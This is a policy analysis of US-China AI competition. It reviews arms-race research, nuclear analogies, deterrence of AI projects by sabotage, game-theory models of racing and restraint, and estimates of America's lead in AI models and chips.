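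The 77% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the disputes that ended peacefully had no build-up before them either. In one of Diehl's tables, about 12% of disputes without a build-up became wars. The rate was roughly twice as high for disputes with a build-up, but there were so few wars that the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) retested the link between arming and war using several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. Sample found the link in every combination, even after she removed the most disputed pairs from the world wars. In one test that used Diehl's measure and a larger set of disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the 204 other disputes (8%). Wallace therefore seems to have been right that there is a link, but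 he greatly exaggerated its strength.

A link between arms races and war does not prove that arming caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious. For example, two countries that claim the same province may arm because they expect to fight over it, and they might have fought even without the new weapons. Sample's later work suggests that nuclear weapons may make arms races less likely to end in war, which matters here because the United States and China both have them.

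These percentages don't apply directly to America and China, because they describe spending on ordinary armed forces, which AI has not yet pushed up much, and cover only what happens once a serious military dispute has begun. They do suggest that a confrontation over Taiwan would be more dangerous if both sides had first spent a few years arming rapidly.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

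Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between great powers more stable. In her view, states blunder into war mainly because they misjudge what their rivals can and intend to do. Such mistakes are most likely before AGI arrives, when everyone expects it but nobody knows how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, leaving less time for such crises. Once built, AGI could help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

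Kreps adds that governments and competing companies would need to see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each was using, but not how the models work. She concedes that a state could fall behind if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own.

Her argument depends mostly on that condition. By her reasoning, a fast race in secret would be frightening, while a slow one in the open might be fairly safe. But openness may not calm a rival. Chinese officials became more anxious after Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do, because people can know what a system can do without knowing how its owner will use it.

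Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. They also gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage admits that better procedures may explain part of the change. Like Katzke and Futerman, he fears that a race could provoke a preventive attack or end in a loss of control. He also warns of "flash wars", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can step in, and of AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks by terrorists or criminals.

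Brundage also reads the Cold War differently. He thinks Washington and Moscow reached a fairly stable balance because they had years to develop ideas about deterrence and talk to each other. If he is right, the two sides learned to coexist as nuclear powers during the long period that Kreps wants to shorten.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the wait will be. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, going faster would shorten the uncertainty very little and would take away time governments need to prepare.

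### What nuclear history can teach

Bessent says America's defences would be worthless if China won the AI race. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely, because nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it dangerous for either to invade, however large their advantage in wealth or conventional forces.

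Undoing nuclear deterrence would take a flawless first strike or a flawless missile defence. For such a strike, an attacker would need to find every submarine, bomber and mobile launcher, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work the first time. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chances of success. The other side could also add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country.

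If Fearon is right, a country that comes second in AI can still protect itself against invasion with nuclear weapons, and the case for a desperate race is much weaker. But nuclear weapons would not stop China from selling surveillance systems abroad or winning customers for its models. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, and he worries more about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Even the fear of losing its nuclear deterrent may lead a country to build more weapons or put them on higher alert.

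Nuclear history is also a record of what governments tried. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. This history is a reason to doubt Anthropic's hope that a large American lead will bring favourable terms, since Beijing may see those terms as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

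The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. Rivals would therefore stay close behind, so a country that put off its safety work until just before it built powerful AI would have little time to do it.

Hatz also describes work by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required the two sides to work closely and risk exposing secrets, so they needed a good deal of trust. This finding qualifies Rendall and colleagues' hope that rivals will share methods for controlling AI. A government can publish a general method without trusting anyone, but helping a rival install it may reveal how both countries' systems work.

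The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails where it depends on features particular to the bomb. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, AI has thousands, most of them peaceful. Governments built the bomb, whereas companies build AI and can copy it in moments. A nuclear test also proves that a country has the bomb, but no comparable event would show that a company had built superintelligence. Hatz argues that the comparison is still worth making, because it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

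### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had called on Trump to win the "AI War" two months before the paper came out. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

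Hendrycks and colleagues think that something close to mutual deterrence already keeps the great powers from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. In their view, if one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start by hacking its training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Each state knows that its rivals could do this, so none would make the attempt.

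If the threat of sabotage works, it restrains rivals who don't trust each other and have signed no agreement. It also creates a problem for people who want America to pull far ahead, because a commanding lead would invite an attack. But the threat is much harder to rely on than nuclear retaliation, because a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, while a nuclear power can retaliate after it has been hit.

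A state first has to know what its rival is doing. Kreps points out that progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computers. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote the collection's paper on preventing attacks on AI projects, also expects outsiders to struggle to judge how close a rival is. Supporters of MAIM can cite Katzke and Futerman, who argue that such a large project would be hard to keep secret. But a satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections.

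Rivals would also need to recognise a bid for dominance. Brundage complains that people use "AGI" and "superintelligence" in so many senses that the words are often little help. If AI improves in small steps, no single step may seem worth a war, and a state that keeps waiting for a clearer sign may wait too long. Companies in both countries could also say, truthfully, that they were only building a better product. A vague limit might still work if cautious governments stayed well away from it. But the vagueness would also make states more likely to attack a harmless project by mistake, so Hendrycks and colleagues want them to agree in advance which projects are acceptable.

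The threat must also be believable. Mueller lists ways to make sabotage less effective, such as hiding or strengthening facilities, or spreading the work over many sites, including some in allied countries. A company with a safe copy of its model could start again after losing a data centre. But Mueller also argues that attacks could work, because an AI project depends on chip factories, power lines and researchers as well as data centres, and an attacker needs to find only one weak point. Some attacks also take so few resources that they are worth trying even if they will probably fail. Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a determined country than to stop it, and each delay would give that country a reason to protect its next project better.

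China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let America build AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to make better use of them. Chinese labs already learn a great deal from American models, and sabotage would end that. Fearon's argument also supports this view, since a country that trusts its nuclear weapons has less reason to risk a war over AI. Mueller also offers the best counterargument. He stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack.

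Finally, sabotage must not lead to a wider war. A government whose data centres had been bombed would be under great pressure to retaliate. A secret cyberattack is safer, but the victim might mistake it for a technical fault or blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make clear how they would escalate, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both ideas would limit the damage, but an attack that kills few people is also easier to order. Remote data centres could therefore make sabotage more common.

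Mueller describes three ways to discourage such attacks: protect the targets, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival so that it sees less reason to attack. MAIM works only if states leave their AI projects exposed, and few governments would do that on purpose. In the Cold War, Washington and Moscow did agree to stay vulnerable to each other, but through a treaty that limited their missile defences. MAIM would probably need something similar, with agreed limits on dangerous projects and a way to see them. Supporters of coordinated restraint want much the same from an AI treaty.

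## Game-theory models of an AI race

Whether states would keep to limits on AI depends on what each could gain by breaking them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work this out. A modeller lists the players, their options and how much each player values each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. An equilibrium can be stable even if both players dislike it.

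Some people say America and China are trapped in a race, and others say both countries could stop. Both camps usually consider the same two options, racing and holding back, but disagree about how good or bad the outcomes would be.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence. Each state values a safe win at 100, a safe win by its rival at 20, mutual restraint at 70 and a catastrophe at 0. These numbers are only illustrative.

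A catastrophe ruins both states. Its probability is q if one state races alone and p if both race. A state that races alone and avoids a catastrophe wins. If both race, each wins half the time, so a race that ends safely is worth 60 on average (half of 100 plus half of 20). A state's average results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 70 | 20(1 − q) |
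| State races | 100(1 − q) | 60(1 − p) |

If the rival holds back, a state has no reason to race as long as 100(1 − q) is at most 70, which means that q is at least 0.3. If the rival races, the state should race too when 60(1 − p) is more than 20(1 − q). Three sets of probabilities give three different games:

| q | p | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
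| 0.1 | 0.2 | Racing gives 90, holding back 70 | Racing gives 48, holding back 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Racing gives 60, holding back 70 | Racing gives 30, holding back 12 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Racing gives 60, holding back 70 | Racing gives 6, holding back 12 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and each gets a payoff of 48, although each would get 70 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this unless a state that breaks its promise is punished. In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. When a race between the two states is almost certain to end in disaster, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races, because joining the race would mostly add to the danger.

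A fourth game arises if racing alone is fairly safe but racing together is not. With q at 0.1 and p at 0.8, a state gets 90 by racing against a rival that holds back. Against a rival that races, it gets 12 by racing too and 18 by holding back. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state then has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop racing.

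In the trust dilemma with q at 0.4 and p at 0.5, a state scores 10 points lower by racing than by holding back if its rival holds back. If its rival races, the state scores 18 points lower by holding back. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 64% (18 ÷ 28).

Katzke and Futerman argue that states need less trust when a race would be worse. If p rises to 0.7, a state needs to be only 38% sure that its rival will hold back. The required confidence also depends on how much a state would lose by racing alone. If q were 0.31 instead of 0.4, mutual restraint would still be worth 70 and mutual racing 30, but a state would have to be 94% sure of its rival, because racing alone would leave it only one point worse off than mutual restraint. Inspections that are good enough when q is 0.4 could fall far short when it is 0.31.

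### If the rival's victory looks worse

Bessent's warnings imply that a Chinese victory is worth close to 0. If the example uses 0 instead of 20, a race that ends safely is worth 50 on average, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Racing is then the best response to a rival that races, however dangerous the race is, as long as there is some chance of survival. With q at 0.4 and p at 0.9, a state facing a racing rival gets 5 if it races and 0 if it holds back, so a clear case for restraint becomes a trust dilemma. With p at 0.5, it remains a trust dilemma, but the trust required rises from 64% to 71%.

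Placing a lower value on a rival's victory makes no difference to a state whose rival holds back, because that state is comparing its own victory with mutual restraint. So someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction can still favour a treaty if there is good reason to expect China to keep it. Placing a low value on mutual restraint weakens the case for a treaty more. If American leaders valued it at only 50, perhaps because it would waste their lead in chips, they would want to race alone unless q was at least 0.5.

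Much of the policy dispute is about these numbers, so people who agree on every step of the reasoning can still reach opposite conclusions. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, think that any race to superintelligence would probably be fatal, so they put p and q close to 1. Drexel doubts that either side can win for good, which narrows the gap between the values of victory and defeat. Trump expects winning to help with the risks, which makes sense only if q is small.

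### More teams, more enmity and more information

In the example a state either races or doesn't, but a real developer can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of that choice. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
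3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

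Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose safety level s, a team that lowers its own level slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the level of enmity. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases lowering safety adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so teams take fewer precautions as enmity or the number of teams grows. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

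Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies the formulas with μ = 2, which means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
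|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Surprisingly, teams take fewer risks when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength, because they can't tell whether a gamble would help them. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and a team that knows a rival is close behind does so to stay in front.

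The results about information and the number of teams have exceptions. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it through joint projects and shared discoveries.

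### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added luck to a version with two states. Their model's "decisiveness", m, is how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))). A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and an 88% chance when m is 20.

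Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state gains more by cutting corners when a small improvement is likely to win the race. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. If two states learn each other's strength, they may find that they are far apart, which gives the weaker one less reason to compete, or that they are close, which leads both to cut corners. In one simulation, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was safer than secrecy when the decisiveness parameter, m, was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above. This qualifies Kreps's hope that rivals would be calmer if they could see each other's test results. Openness should help most while nobody knows which research will pay off.

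The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb would work, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4% of America's GDP. Its scientists went ahead with the first test even though some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

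If this pattern holds for AI, confident forecasts are themselves dangerous. Aschenbrenner's claim that more computing power will predictably lead to AGI encourages each government to believe that a little extra speed will decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if such beliefs are wrong, they raise the risk without any benefit.

The paper's other historical examples are less convincing. It describes the missile race of the late 1950s as one in which secrecy led a state that thought it was behind to take risks. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 America had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper's example of two close rivals who could see each other's progress is the space race. But both races were between the same two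 governments, and Khrushchev made his boast in October 1957, the same month that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The model can describe different kinds of race, but someone who didn't know how each race had turned out would have struggled to say which kind it was.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model in two ways that matter for America and China. The original version assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's carelessness cause one too, both states become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is closer to AI, since the country in second place also runs powerful systems. They also consider a state that minds disasters less than its rival does, as they expect of autocracies. The more cautious state responds by lowering its own standards, which makes both countries less safe.

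### Safety gains that states spend on speed

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that must decide whether to use a new technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are avoiding the most dangerous versions, research that makes those versions safer can lead the states to start using them. Economists call this risk compensation. Better brakes, for example, can encourage people to drive faster. The extra use of the technology can cancel the benefit of the research or even increase the total risk.

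In the worked example, the two states start in the trust dilemma, where q is 0.4 and p is 0.5. Both are holding back, so there is no risk of catastrophe. Safety researchers then make a breakthrough that cuts q to 0.2 and p to 0.3. A state that races alone now gets 80, more than the 70 it gets from restraint, and it still does better by racing if its rival races. Both therefore race, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 30%. If the researchers had cut p to 0.01, both states would still have raced, but the risk would have been only 1%.

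This is a problem for Rendall and colleagues' proposal that rivals share safety research. Sharing would help if the states were racing anyway, as the two countries' companies arguably are, but it could do harm if the states were holding back mainly because they feared losing control of AI.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is sometimes safer. If the rivals are very hostile and the state behind is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe system to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If hostility is moderate, or the state behind is too weak to have much chance, it will use the unsafe system only if it catches up. A large lead might therefore discourage China from gambling, as supporters of an American lead hope. But a small lead over a capable and hostile China could be more dangerous than no lead, and a policy of widening the lead would have to pass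 through that stage first.

### Prisoner's dilemma or moratorium

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether states would slow down. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) study an economy in which AI can do more and more work but people have too little time to check it. They describe relations between states as a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma", in which governments neglect checks to avoid falling behind, because nations care more about relative capability than about safety. They conclude that slowing down alone is too risky for any country.

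That amounts to assuming a low q or a very high value for winning. Anyone who thinks racing alone is dangerous enough can accept their economics and reject the prisoner's dilemma. But they also propose changing the payoffs through a coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if suppliers could prove they met safety standards.

Suppose that, in the worked prisoner's dilemma, being shut out of those markets subtracts 25 points from a state's payoff whenever it races and no catastrophe follows. Racing alone would then be worth 67.5 (75 × 0.9), slightly less than restraint, and the game would become a trust dilemma. The penalty might work on Chinese exporters. It would be harder to use against America, whose own market would be the coalition's largest, and it would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to let it dominate everyone else.

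Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May, argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model two states each choose to pause or race, and a winner that has raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Four other quantities affect the choice:

- The capability gap: how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W: how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
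- Technological uncertainty, σ: how unsure everyone is that effort will lead to superintelligence.
- The cost of catastrophe, C: how bad losing control would be, compared with how good a safe win would be.

When the states are level in the race, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if C is at least (W ÷ 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1. The paper has a second formula for when a state should pause even if its rival races. The table gives the results for three settings that Roussel and colleagues examine.

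| Setting, with the states level | C at which a mutual pause is stable | C at which a state should pause even alone |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 times, both pause without an agreement. Someone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as victory would be good should therefore pause whatever the rival does, even though the risk is only 15%.

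If one state is well ahead, it may pause while its rival keeps racing. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice still wins 62% of the time if it pauses and its rival races. If C is 2, the leader does best to pause and the rival does best to race. This partly supports Amodei's view that a lead lets its holder be careful, but in this case the danger comes mainly from the state behind.

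The word "moratorium" is misleading because when both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, with complete safety. The states are choosing between building superintelligence carelessly and building it with perfect precautions, which makes pausing look like a smaller sacrifice than it would be under a treaty that stopped development for decades. A state that also expected to give up the benefits of superintelligence would need a stronger reason to stop.

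Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Much of this evidence concerns scientists and the public, and the American measures came from the Biden administration. Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 suggests that public alarm does not automatically change a president's view. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Anyone can check the formulas, but the 15% figure and the claim about rising concern are worth checking closely for these reasons.

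### A rivalry with no known end

In all these games except the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state decides only once. Real governments decide repeatedly, and a state that cheats this year may face retaliation next year. Repetition can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

States could also play the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example every year, with the numbers measuring one year's results. In this version, a catastrophe spoils only the year in which it happens, which fits a serious accident but not extinction. Each state holds back until the other races, then races every year afterwards. A state that races first gains 20 points in that year (90 instead of 70) and loses 22 in each later year (48 instead of 70). Racing first therefore gives it no overall advantage, on average, if the chance that the rivalry continues for another year is at least 48% (20 ÷ 42).

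The agreement can hold only if the game has no known end. If both states knew that it would stop in 2035, neither would have anything to lose by racing that year. Since both would race in 2035 anyway, neither would have a reason to hold back in 2034, and the same logic would apply to every earlier year, so the agreement would fail from the start. In this respect a permanent rivalry helps cooperation, though people often take it as proof that cooperation is hopeless.

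Secrecy weakens the effect because a cheater that can hide for four years collects the extra 20 points four times before any punishment begins. In that case, the yearly chance that the rivalry continues has to be at least 83%, and higher still for governments that care less about the distant future.

An irreversible breakthrough is worse, because it can put the cheater beyond punishment. In the earlier case, the rival discovers cheating after a year. If that year of cheating also brings a 20% chance of permanent victory, worth 100 points in every later year, restraint holds only when the rivalry has at least a 63% chance of continuing each year. If the chance of victory is above 42%, the threat of a future race cannot sustain restraint, however long the rivalry lasts.

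Repeated play is therefore a better argument for limiting what companies do often and visibly, such as releasing models, than for banning a secret final step to superintelligence. It also works badly if states punish honest mistakes forever. A government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project could start a race that nobody wanted. Threatening to race for a limited time and then return to restraint may be wiser, although it deters less.

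A pact can also reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Either state can stop cooperating if the other cheats, so the pact needs no outside enforcer. When the prize for technological leadership is large, however, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the states is within a certain range. Such a bargain between America and China would probably include technology that Washington now tries to keep from Chinese companies.

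### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one player with one set of values. In practice, companies do most of the racing, and they care about different things. In a 2023 essay in Time, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, pointed out that most people lose little if one technology company beats another, but the companies' investors and researchers may lose a lot. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to sprint, believing they would sprint more carefully than their neighbour.

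Competition between companies also puts more than two teams in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually make the race more dangerous. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not remove that danger unless each government also restrained its own companies, which it can do by law.

Domestic politics also changes the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president plays a separate game against the other party, on a four-year cycle. A president who expects to leave office before any catastrophe may think mostly about the next election, in which looking weak on China could lose votes. In the repeated game, such a president gives little weight to the later years, when the other side would punish cheating. The election cycle could also encourage restraint if voters become frightened enough of AI.

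The choice between racing and stopping is also too crude. Pacing falls somewhere between the two. Roussel and colleagues accept that their model would be more realistic with a third option, doing more safety work while development continues. They expect this option to be rational only under very specific conditions, which they have not worked out.

Leaders may also disagree about the danger. Suppose American leaders believe the numbers that produce a prisoner's dilemma (q = 0.1, p = 0.2), while Chinese leaders believe those that produce a trust dilemma (q = 0.4, p = 0.5). America races whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it sees that America will. If Chinese leaders instead thought there was a 90% chance of catastrophe if both countries raced, they would hold back while America raced alone.

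A government that wants to win the race has a motive to exaggerate the dangers of AI when it talks to its rival, while privately discounting them. Each side knows this, so one side's sincere warning may sound like a trick to the other. Evidence that both can examine for themselves, such as the findings of a joint accident investigation, would be harder to dismiss.

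## How large the American lead is, how long it can last and what it is worth

Several of the game-theory models imply different strategies for a state that is far ahead and one that is only just ahead. Most 2026 estimates put America's lead in AI models at four months to a year. Its lead in computing power is much larger, and the export controls are meant to turn that into a longer lead in AI models.

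### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. On the index it used, which combines the results of many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier version of the comparison, it had found a gap of three months and 7 points.

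People often treat the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models as China's lag, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. But Anthropic says Chinese labs have started keeping their best models to themselves, so China's actual lag may be smaller. American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which makes the American lead look too small in comparisons of released models.

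The lag varies by task. It was about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. Estimates for Chinese labs in particular tend to be a little higher. ChinaTalk, for example, estimates six or seven months, and Amodei estimates six to 12.

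Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, could be ahead of America's leading models or behind them, depending on the comparison. Of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot chose the tests and, like any company, had reason to choose ones that suited its model.

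On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Chinese models have reached the top five, but none had taken and held first place as of the State of AI Report's last check. First place may matter less than it used to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its success, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work. Chinese developers can therefore remain the same number of months behind but lose fewer customers, because a customer whose work an older model can do has little reason to pay for a newer one.

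Chinese models are further behind on safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, tested Chinese and American models using a common trick for getting round their restrictions. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. R1-0528 dates from 2025, but an independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused far fewer dangerous requests than American models.

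### Why China is short of chips

An AI chip combines processors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. American controls make it harder for China to buy finished chips, manufacture processors or obtain HBM.

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. In May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that exporters also need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

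The controls also stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced AI chips from TSMC in Taiwan. These companies depend on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC uses older machines and prints some layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to hold about twice as many transistors as Chinese chips in the same area until at least 2030.

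Memory is currently the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before Washington restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them that year. It expects half to use slower memory, only about 240,000 to use Chinese-made HBM, and the rest to depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

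### Where the compute estimates come from

Anthropic says that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This matches an estimate in *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire (2025), which multiplies the number of chips each company would make by the power of each chip. McGuire deliberately favoured Huawei by assuming that it would make two million chips in 2026, twice as many as in his main estimate, which gave Huawei less than 3%. He wants to keep export controls, so an assumption that favours Huawei makes his case more convincing.

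Epoch AI made its own estimate and also got just under 4%. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, about four times as many as Huawei, and each Nvidia chip to be nearly seven times as powerful on paper as a Huawei chip.

The other figure Anthropic cites is an American advantage of roughly 11 to one over China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes it to an unnamed "one study", so readers cannot check the assumptions from its account. The figure is also a forecast of the advantage if Washington tightened its controls, not an estimate of today's gap.

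Other estimates differ widely because they count different things. David Feith, a supporter of chip controls, gave Congress an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that compares Huawei's output with America's. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) covers all the new computing power each country would obtain in 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* compares the computing power each country owns, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds what Chinese companies rent. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips without adjusting for how powerful they are.

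| Source | What it compares | Advantage over China |
|---|---|---|
| Feith, citing IFP | American output in 2026 with Huawei's | 43 to 111 times |
| McGuire | Nvidia's output in 2026 with Huawei's, on generous assumptions | 25 times |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output in 2026 with Huawei's | About 25 times |
| IFP | New computing power in 2026, without smuggling or American sales to China | 21 to 49 times |
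| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Computing power that each country will own in 2026 | More than 20 times |
| Anthropic, citing an unnamed study | Computing power each could use if controls were tighter | 11 times |
| ChinaTalk | Everything China can use with the rest of the world's total | 7 times |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | 3 times |

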